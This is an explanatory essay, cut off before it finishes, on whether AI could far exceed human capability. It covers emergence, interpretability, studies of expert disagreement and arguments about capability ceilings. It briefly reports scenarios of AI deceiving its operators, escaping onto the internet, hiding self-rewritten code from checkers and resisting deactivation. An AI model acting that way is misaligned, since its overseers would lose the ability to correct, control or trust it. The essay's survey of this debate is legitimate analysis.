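# Could AI become far more capable than humans? The disagreement, and the arguments from emergence and explainability

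## The question, the two positions and the basic terms

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds the best human performance by a wide margin across most cognitive tasks. Experts disagree about whether anyone could build such a system, and they now argue mostly about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One side argues that because these models have developed abilities that nobody predicted, and nobody can fully explain how the models work, nobody can tell where the abilities will stop. The other side replies that engineers have usually come to understand complex technologies some time after building them, and that nobody has ever understood one completely.

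To meet the definition, a system must outperform humans across a broad range of domains, and by a wide margin. Calculators have beaten people at arithmetic for over a century, and computers now play Go and poker better than any human, but each of these machines is superhuman in only one domain. A system that matched a competent professional at everything would not qualify either. It would be closer to artificial general intelligence, which *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes as AI that can automate most of the tasks humans perform. Real systems are hard to place on such a scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies, calls AI capabilities "jagged" because the leading systems of 2025 solved olympiad mathematics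 problems at gold-medal level but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

### Possibility, timing and foresight

People often confuse three separate questions about AI far more capable than humans. The first is whether it is possible at all, by any method and at any date. The second is whether anyone will build it soon, with the methods, chips, data and money now available. The third is whether people could foresee its abilities before training it, or at least before releasing it.

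Whether superintelligence is possible, when it might arrive and whether people could foresee it are separate questions. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Ten speakers argued that present progress is narrow and gradual, and that true general intelligence may need breakthroughs beyond current methods. This argument is about timing. It leaves possibility open, and if anything it suggests that the right breakthroughs would be enough. Also on timing, Bengio and colleagues treat a slowdown, a continuation of the current pace and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible between now and 2030. Foresight is a separate question because superintelligence could arrive soon and on a schedule everyone had predicted, or a technology could surprise its makers every year and then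 stall far below human level.

The fact that nobody predicted an ability does not show that AI abilities have no limit. Even if current methods will not produce AI far more capable than humans, other methods might.

### How people make a language model

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

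1. Developers choose an architecture (how many layers of simple computing units the network has and how they connect), a body of text, and a training objective. The strengths of the connections are numbers called parameters, or weights. They determine what the network computes, and at the start they are more or less random.
2. In pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a piece of a word). Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20. The error on this example is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The average of such errors is the loss, and lower is better.
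3. An algorithm works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the parameter a little in the helpful direction. In symbols, w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. "Paris" might now get 0.25, for an error of 1.39.
4. Computers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.
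5. In post-training, developers continue with narrower material. They may reward answers that people prefer, or answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics and coding. Then they connect the model to tools, filters and a chat window.

No one writes down how a language model should add, translate or find a bug. By contrast, engineers build a calculator's procedures into it, so if someone asks why it returned 579 for 123 + 456, they can point to the part that does addition and explain how it works. If a language model gives the same answer, its developers can print every parameter and every multiplication, but this complete record explains very little about why the model gave it.

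People can build a language model and still be unable to explain it, because they design the training process and that process produces the procedure the model follows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as the difference between building something and growing it. They note that this ignorance is odd, since researchers know every weight, can rerun any computation exactly, and can alter any part of the network, much like a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe. To describe what is missing, they borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: the goal a computation serves, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical operations that carry out the algorithm. For a language model, people know the physical operations essentially completely but mostly don't know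 the algorithm.

"Cannot explain" might mean "cannot yet explain" or "can never explain", and the difference matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms inside networks that generalise well. They have not shown this, but present it as something their field must assume in order to succeed.

### Emergence

The word "emergence" is used for two different ideas. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, and strongly emergent when nobody could deduce it from the parts even in principle. Neither side relies on strong emergence here. One of his examples of weak emergence is a shared computer that overloads at around 35 users. No programmer need have set that limit, since it follows from how the parts of the system interact, and a patient enough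 person could have worked it out beforehand.

Chalmers adds that emergence of this kind is partly psychological, because it depends on what a given observer finds hard to deduce. A list of emergent phenomena can therefore shrink as observers learn more. The philosopher Mark Bedau wanted a firmer definition. On his account, which *Strengthening Weak Emergence* takes up, a state of a system is weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the starting state and the dynamics. If the abilities of language models were emergent in Bedau's sense, the only way to find out what a model can do would be to train it, or something equivalent to it, and observe the result.

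Research on language models uses the word more narrowly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would have missed it. "Larger" refers to scale, the amount of computation, data and parameters that go into training. Scaling laws, by contrast, are fitted formulas that relate loss or task performance to scale, and some have tracked loss across more than seven orders of magnitude. Three-digit addition is a standard example of an emergent ability. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers dispute how many of the jumps in language models are steady progress hidden by pass-or-fail scoring, much as a child's balance improves during the weeks when she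 still falls off her bicycle.

Some scientists object to how the word "emergence" is used. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that it properly means that a system has come to support a new, simpler description that predicts its behaviour without the fine detail. Engineers can design a bridge without quantum mechanics because matter at that size supports such a description. This change need not be sudden, and a leap in a test score is not evidence of it unless somebody also looks inside the network for new internal representations. The difference matters for the main argument because a surprising score shows that a forecast failed but gives very little information about what the network is now doing.

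### Interpretability, explainability and opacity

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computation, whereas behavioural testing only records what the model does. A typical finding is a circuit, a small part of the network that researchers claim carries out one identifiable computation. Such a claim can predict the model's outputs and still be false. For example, if a pupil has memorised that 12 × 12 is 144, the explanation that she does long multiplication predicts her answer but is wrong about how she reached it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask that an explanation match the steps inside the model as well as its outputs.

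Explainability is broader. It means that a person can get a correct and usable account of why a system did what it did. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her repayments would exceed 40% of her income, and that was the real reason, she has such an account without knowing how the bank's software works.

Opacity is the lack of such an account, for a given person and purpose. The braking software in a car is opaque to the driver but not to the engineer who wrote it. Unusually, language models are opaque even to their developers for many purposes. This opacity is a matter of degree, since a developer may predict a model's loss quite accurately without knowing why it gave a particular answer.

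### The two positions

Koçak and colleagues find a tension between design and emergence at the centre of the debate about existential risk. The tension is over whether AI is an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control its behaviour, or a process whose capabilities and failures go beyond what people can foresee. The two positions below concern this tension only as it applies to capability.

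Position A:

1. Training produces a model's abilities, and nobody specifies most of them in advance.
2. Larger models have repeatedly shown abilities that people did not foresee from smaller ones.
3. Nobody can explain the internals of these models well enough to work out what a larger successor will be able to do.
4. To know that abilities will stop at some level, people would need either a reliable record of predicting them or a theory of how they arise that implies a limit.
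5. Step 2 casts doubt on the record, and step 3 means that nobody has the theory.
6. So there is no known ceiling, at human level or anywhere else, and nobody is entitled to rule out AI far more capable than humans.

The history of one test shows why holders of this view distrust claimed limits. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues report that the later PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did clearly better than chance without the major changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed. This is only one case, but in it more scale overcame a plausible obstacle that experts had named.

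The argument depends mostly on step 4, but somebody might derive a ceiling from physics or the theory of computation without understanding any particular model. Step 6 is also easy to misread as a stronger claim than it is. "No known ceiling" describes the state of human knowledge, and it would be true today even if language models stopped improving next year. Concluding that "superintelligence is likely" requires a further premise, for instance that present trends will continue.

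Position B:

1. AI develops gradually, through many rounds of building, testing and correction, and developers learn something in each round.
2. People have usually come to understand complex technologies after building them, and have used them well in the meantime.
3. Language models are open to study in the same way, so today's gaps in explanation are what one would expect at this stage.
4. To count a system as understood only when someone can explain everything relevant to its behaviour is to apply a standard that no complex technology has met.
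5. Gaps in explanation are therefore no evidence of extraordinary abilities to come, and present progress gives no independent sign of them.
6. So there is no special cause for alarm or for extreme expectations.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known sceptics, reasons partly along these lines. In the paraphrase that Koçak and colleagues extracted, he holds that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and that gradual, iterative development can manage them. People who accept Position B can still expect AI to be powerful. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will develop in a predictable and limited way, and some of the people they include under it expect machines to take over nearly all human work.

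Step 5 is the weak point. Gaps in explanation are not evidence of a low limit on AI capability either, so the conclusion depends on the claim about present progress, which needs its own data. Krakauer and colleagues give a different reason for modest expectations. They expect language models to exceed humans at many separate skills, as calculators do at arithmetic, but they reserve the word "intelligence" for the ability to solve many problems with a few ideas linked by analogy. They see no proof that language models have this ability. But superintelligence as defined above depends on performance, so a system with enough separate skills would qualify. Their objection applies to superintelligence only if such a system would fail on problems unlike those it was trained on.

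The two conclusions are compatible, since it could be true both that nobody knows of a ceiling and that nobody has good reason to expect superintelligence. The two sides disagree about what to assume until AI is better understood, and about whether that understanding will come before it is needed. Both can be right about the pace of progress, because a model's average error can fall smoothly while one particular ability stays near zero and then appears.

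### Why the dispute bears on catastrophic risk

Much of the disagreement about whether AI could cause a catastrophe comes from disagreement about how capable it will become. Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture. They report that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible in the near term expect humans to be unable to control it unless researchers first solve alignment, the problem of making a system act on its operators' goals. Those experts disagree about whether a solution will come in time. Someone who expects slower and more limited progress may never need to consider that question. Separately, it matters whether people can foresee a dangerous ability, because then they can prepare for it. Otherwise they must either take precautions against something that may never appear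 or wait until it does. Policymakers face a version of this choice that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

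## What surveys and studies of argument show about the disagreement

Several research teams have studied what experts disagree about when they disagree about AI. One team used language models to analyse years of podcast interviews, another had sceptics and people worried about AI argue with each other for eight weeks, and others sent out questionnaires. Most of them asked about catastrophe and only incidentally about how capable AI could become, so their results are less direct evidence about superintelligence than the headlines suggest. Still, they show fairly well that people on both sides mostly accept the same facts about current systems and disagree about what will happen next.

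### Which premises the two sides dispute

Koçak and colleagues analysed nearly every Lex Fridman podcast episode from April 2018 to March 2026. At each stage, two language models (DeepSeek and Claude) did the work independently, and a third (GPT-4.1) compared their answers and produced a final version. The models first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then split the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them. This produced 1,943 conclusions, and a typical argument had about five premises.

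The models gave every premise one of five labels:

- Factual premises describe what is or was the case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, said that AI systems train on computers connected to the internet.
- Forecasts describe what will be the case. LeCun said that superintelligence will arrive gradually.
- Causal premises connect a cause to an effect. LeCun also said that gradual development lets engineers add guardrails as they go.
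- Definitional premises fix what something is or counts as. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy said that controlling superintelligence forever amounts to building a perpetual safety machine.
- Evaluative premises say what is good, bad or required. The investor Marc Andreessen said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.

On existential risk, the models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. They classified the two conclusions as inconsistent with each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. They then searched for the premises that conflicted, and marked a conflict as a root disagreement if it would remain even after the two speakers had resolved all their others.

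Raw counts of these collisions would mislead, because guests use some types of premise much more than others. If four of the ten premises in a pair of arguments are factual, one would expect about 40% of the collisions to be factual by chance. So for each pair, Koçak and colleagues calculated

expected share of a type = premises of that type in both arguments ÷ all premises in both arguments

and compared the average with what the models had found.

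| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 (6.4 to 16.9) |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 (11.1 to 19.0) |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) |

The guests talk about facts more than anything else, but they disagree over them only half as often as one would expect. Some of this is unsurprising, since an argument about extinction is about the future, and people trying to persuade an audience tend to pick facts that nobody will contest. But the method can produce other results, because when the same models analysed arguments about relationships with chatbots, forecasts were no more common among the root disagreements than among the premises.

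The finding that values cause little of the disagreement is less certain. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the language models also inferred premises that an argument needed but the speaker never stated. Inferred premises make up 42.5% of the evaluative premises in the data, so the finding depends partly on how well the models inferred them.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero.

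LeCun argues that superintelligence will come through a series of slightly smarter systems. Engineers will first build something about as smart as a cat, put guardrails on it, and then move on to smarter systems. He compares this to the turbojet, which became safe through decades of refinement, without a general theory of safety to start from. He expects many groups to be building AI at once, so people can use the good systems against any that go rogue. He adds that past technological breakthroughs have always provoked countermeasures.

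Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible, like perpetual motion. Control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more, since a mistake that caused extinction could not be fixed. Mathematical proofs about software can approach certainty but not reach it, and a system that rewrites itself could store parts of its code where nobody is checking.

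The models' output lists seven disagreements between these arguments and labels three as root disagreements. The most important is about a forecast of whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four of the other disagreements depend on it, including whether better AI is automatically safer and whether the turbojet or the perpetual motion machine is the better comparison. The other two root disagreements are whether good AI systems could make a catastrophe recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to a risk that allows no second attempt.

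Neither LeCun nor Yampolskiy disputes that superintelligence will exist. LeCun's first premise is about how it will emerge, and Yampolskiy's whole argument is about controlling it once it exists. Their disagreement about risk, the most extreme in the corpus, is compatible with complete agreement about how capable machines can become.

The comparison also shows how rough the method is. The models were supposed to record only claims that cannot both be true, but AI could both develop gradually and rewrite itself, so the central forecast "collision" is a difference in what each man thinks matters. Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students check the arguments that the models extracted from 30 guest summaries, and both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. This was better than an earlier version had done, but the students rechecked the same 30 summaries, which is an easier test than a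 fresh sample. They also worked from the summaries and did not check the collisions. When the models looked for collisions, DeepSeek and Claude both found a given conflict 74% of the time and agreed on its exact location 60% of the time. I would not rely on the decimals in the table, but the gaps between the causal, forecast and factual rows are large.

Another pair, Andreessen and Yudkowsky, have a more basic disagreement, which is partly about what counts as evidence. Data about AI progress will not settle that part. Andreessen says that claims about AI killing everyone make no testable predictions and so are not scientific. Yudkowsky replies in effect with a specific scenario, in which a system deceives its operators, finds security flaws and escapes onto the internet.

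### What the guests said about capability

Koçak and colleagues also had the models group the arguments on each side by their causal explanations. The researchers themselves interpreted those groups as "emergence" and "design", a division that covers more than capability. One of the main "design" arguments is that AI lacks the drive to dominate because humans designed it and it did not evolve by natural selection, but a machine without that drive could still outperform every human at everything.

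One part of the catalogue does cover how quickly decisive AI capability could emerge, with 21 optimistic arguments and 35 pessimistic ones. Besides the ten speakers who see no near-term path to superintelligence, two pointed out that the necessary computing infrastructure takes years to build. One argued that improving any part of a complex system creates bottlenecks elsewhere. He gave the example of science, which also builds on its own results and, in his view, consumes exponentially more resources while its output grows only linearly.

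The pessimists mostly assume rapid growth in capability and describe what would go wrong. None of their five causal stories under this question has the form of Position A. Poor understanding appears in one, as a reason failures would do more damage. The optimists rely more on unpredictability. Two of them argued that complex computations are irreducible, meaning nobody can work out the result without running them, and that simple stories about AI causing extinction are therefore not credible. This argument is close to Bedau's idea of weak emergence, and it counts against confident forecasts of any kind, including forecasts that progress will be slow.

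### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, in April and May 2023, and asked them to work out why. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended these experts, so the concerned group was not a random sample of AI researchers.

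Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that left the human population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. But three of the six people in the concerned group who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so they were responding to events rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

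The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. There is a limit to how much anyone can expect a crux to move them, because a consistent person's current estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates:

P = q × P(if yes) + (1 − q) × P(if no)

where q is the chance that the answer is yes. To illustrate a fairly informative question, Rosenberg and colleagues describe someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%, and 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is indeed about 25%. Four times out of five, this person learns the answer and moves by less than five points.

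The best crux the two camps shared was whether evaluators at ARC Evals, now called METR, would find dangerous autonomous abilities in an AI system before 2030, including the ability to resist deactivation outside a controlled setting. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. So the disagreement about 2100 was mostly not about what AI would be able to do by 2030, or at least not about anything the participants could turn into a question. Another informative crux was whether their own peers would have changed their minds by 2030.

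Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why views barely moved. The groups started from different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought about what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars looking back on collaborations with their opponents said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

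Most of the same team published a further paper on these debates in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Koçak and colleagues cite it as independent support for their own finding, since it also reports little convergence, after months of direct argument, and traces the disagreement to forecasts and causal models. The agreement lends the finding some support because the methods have so little in common. Language models reading transcripts might miss a clash of values that people arguing for weeks would have every opportunity to bring up.

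### Tools and agents

Field surveyed a broader group of people with simpler questions. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements.

The answers tended to fall into two patterns. People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, which Field calls the "controllable tool" view, were also likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to agree that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

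These are clusters of opinions, and many people fit neither. In the survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both.

Field also asked how well people knew ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which does not match these results.) Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

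This is possible, but the evidence is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, which would produce the same correlation. Field ran a small experiment that could have separated these explanations. It randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, some of which argued that AI is dangerous, and found no clear effect on opinions. Five minutes of reading may be too little to change opinions, but the sceptics in the forecasting study had 80 hours and their forecasts moved by only 0.02 percentage points.

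Field's survey also comes closer to the question of superintelligence than the other studies do. Field defined artificial general intelligence as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, and 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce it. Safety researchers were more likely to agree than academics or people in industry, but there were only about ten of them, and most had come through the fellowship that funded the survey. The statement covered only current methods, and respondents answered before the systems of 2026 existed.

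### Why the headline numbers do not line up

A person can give a high answer to one of these surveys and a very low answer to another without contradicting themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their two groups disagreed about one question of capability, which was how long AI would take to far exceed humans in all relevant domains. The groups also disagreed about three questions that aren't about capability: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

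Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a sceptic and a worrier both think there is an 80% chance of AI far more capable than humans by 2100. The sceptic gives it a 5% chance of having dangerous goals, a 10% chance of being able to kill everyone if it does, and a 25% chance that society fails to stop it. The worrier's figures are 60%, 70% and 75%.

- Sceptic: 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.1%
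- Worrier: 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 25%

The real groups began with these same medians, but the two people in this example agree completely about capability. The real participants did disagree about capability, at least about its timing, but we can't tell from their estimates of catastrophe how much they disagreed. One of the sceptics wrote that AIs "could (and likely will) eventually have massive power".

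The two groups' estimates, which had differed more than a hundredfold, were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted other severe harms, such as the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The longer period and the broader definition could each have narrowed the gap, so this does not prove that the dispute is only about timing.

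Surveys about when AI will match or surpass humans also have problems. According to Field, the median respondent to a survey by the research group AI Impacts expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061, and another survey found a median of 2060 for human-level AI. Those estimates are now old, and Field warns that results from even a few years ago may no longer hold, since the release of ChatGPT alone changed how researchers saw progress. Answers also vary with the survey's definition of AGI. And a date for matching or surpassing humans doesn't indicate how far past them AI would go.

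A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong it is that the risk will not. Analysts can express the answers as two numbers, called Belief and Plausibility. In the standard definition, Belief is the weight of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the weight of the evidence against it.

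Suppose the evidence for superintelligence has a weight of 0.1 and the evidence against it has a weight of 0.2, with the remaining 0.7 undecided. Then its Belief is 0.1 and its Plausibility is 0.8. From this same evidence, someone who holds Position A can cite the 0.8 to argue that nobody has ruled superintelligence out, while someone who holds Position B can cite the 0.1 to argue that nobody has given much reason to expect it. If both have to give a single probability in a survey, each must choose a number between 10% and 80%, and the choice will mostly reflect the assumptions they started with.

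### Is the disagreement a sign of an immature field?

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the lack of consensus is a sign that the field is immature. They say experts in a mature technical field do not disagree this much about how a machine works. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger.

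Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring. When physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb, because nobody can build one without understanding it in detail. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI is different because companies grow their systems and can make them more powerful without understanding them any better. They concede that disagreement does not prove their thesis that superintelligence would be lethal, and claim only that such disagreement fits a young, alchemy-like field better than a mature one.

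Their comparison with the Manhattan Project is not very convincing. They say that roughly 100 out of 100 of its scientists would have called global thermonuclear war a substantial risk of global catastrophe. This is a guess about the effects of a war, and scientists could agree about those effects without agreeing about how the bomb works, or vice versa.

The best reply to their argument is that experts in mature fields also disagree about the distant future. Seismologists understand a great deal about faults and still argue about when the next large earthquake will come. If the studies of argument are right, AI experts disagree mostly about forecasts and causes, and much less about present facts. How strongly their disagreement suggests that AI is an immature field then depends on how often mature fields would split over a similar question. If 90% of immature fields would split and 10% of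 mature fields would too, someone who started at even odds should conclude with 90% confidence that AI is immature. If 60% of mature fields would split, that confidence should be only 60%.

Experts can also keep disagreeing because they start from different assumptions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates. People rarely start with the same priors, and the participants in the forecasting study did not.

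This reply only partly answers the argument. Plentiful evidence tends to bring people with different priors into agreement, so if experts' beliefs about superintelligence still depend mainly on their priors, the evidence must be fairly weak. In that limited sense, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the field is immature. But weak evidence undermines confident predictions of superintelligence as much as it does confident denials.

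*Big bang, low bar* argues that when leading scientists warn of a grave danger, others should take the warning seriously even without a consensus, and it criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing concerns about AI as fearmongering. Because the stakes are so high, the danger only has to be credible. A government could reasonably prepare for superintelligence on those grounds while thinking that it will probably never arrive.

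## Theoretical arguments about a ceiling on machine capability

No known law of physics or theorem of computer science limits machines to human ability. Physics does limit computation, since energy is finite and signals cannot travel faster than light, but Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sees little reason to think that human thought is close to those limits. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently produced the best possible mind. Some theorists also name advantages that should make machines far more capable than people. Each of their arguments faces a serious objection, but only one of these objections would put a ceiling near human level. Most are about how fast machines will improve or which methods will work.

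Some computational problems probably have no efficient general solution, which would limit what any machine can do. Muehlhauser (2012), replying to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, accepts this but argues that a program could still vastly outperform humans. For example, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a thousand towns, yet routing software easily beats a human dispatcher.

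### Speed, and the world a mind has to work in

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while computer processors run through billions of cycles a second. This suggests that biology makes brains slow, though the two figures don't give a ratio of thinking speeds, since a neuron and a processor do different work in each step. A machine that thought like a human but a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

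François Chollet, who created the neural network software Keras, objects that intelligence depends on its surroundings. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes much of his case. Chollet argues that a clever human raised in the jungle is just a hairless ape, and that a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve about as much today as a smart person does. As evidence, he says people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional control over the world.

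MIRI replies that all humans have nearly the same brain. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so we can learn little from the differences between people about what a much bigger difference would do. Even the smartest chimpanzees can't build rockets, but humans have reached the Moon. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying any human games and played far better than any human after three days.

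Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that Go is a favourable case for AI because a computer can simulate it perfectly and losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving supplied data to improve the software. That process took over two decades because each round happened on real roads, where mistakes could kill people. So a machine's speed, a huge advantage when it can practise in simulation, helps much less when it has to wait for a drug trial or a harvest.

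Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem. Averaged over all possible problems, no problem-solving method does better than chance, and he concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence. But the real world contains only a patterned subset of those problems. MIRI illustrates this with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias:

chance of heads next = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (all flips so far + 2)

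After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a probability of 5/6 for heads on the next flip. If every sequence of flips were equally likely, the rule would do no better than always saying 50%. If the coin really lands heads 73% of the time, the rule gets close to that figure within a few dozen flips. It would do the same for a coin biased towards tails, so it is more general than assuming 73% from the start, and the theorem allows this. People recognise patterns that the rule misses, such as strict alternation, and the theorem also allows a machine to recognise patterns that people miss.

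### Memory, copying and the limits of language models

People can hold only a few items in mind at once, and every newborn has to learn everything from the beginning. A computer can keep whole libraries available, and developers can copy a trained model, with everything it has learned, and run as many copies as they have chips for. If one copy could do the work of a good scientist, a hundred thousand copies would be a larger research workforce than most countries have.

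Copying a model increases the amount of work it can do, but does not remove its blind spots. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. MIRI attributes their loss to the slowness of human speech, and expects machines to combine their efforts much more efficiently. That may be right, but even with perfect communication, a thousand players who all overlook the same move will still overlook it.

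LeCun argues that language models have blind spots that will keep them below human level. He says that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that the models lack an internal model of the world with which to plan. He has also made a mathematical argument about the way they write. A language model produces one token at a time, and every token becomes part of the input for the next. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and nothing ever brings it back, then

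chance that an answer of n tokens is right = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the per-token error rate e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens is right less than 1% of the time.

The weak assumption is that an answer never recovers from an error. A model that corrects 99 of every 100 such errors has an effective e of 0.001%, and its 5,000-token answers are right 95% of the time. Developers now train models to check their own reasoning, so the formula does not describe a fixed limit. The argument about physical experience is harder to rebut in theory. These objections apply to only one kind of machine, and LeCun expects other methods to succeed.

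*On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling* reports a similar claim by Chollet, that methods relying on language models and scale had reached a plateau. He doubted that they could solve ARC, his set of visual puzzles that each have a new rule to work out, but he called the question empirical. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet calling o3 a "surprising and important step-function increase" and saying that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. Chollet's defenders can say that o3 was no longer a pure language model. But if developers keep changing their methods, the limits that sceptics set for one method are a poor guide to what developers will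 build next.

### Machines that design better machines

The most ambitious argument is that machines will take over the work of improving machines. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

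Chalmers turned this into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI of that kind, superintelligence will follow soon after. (His bar for superintelligence is high. It must be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse.)

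He adds the proviso that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities, as a war or a ban might.

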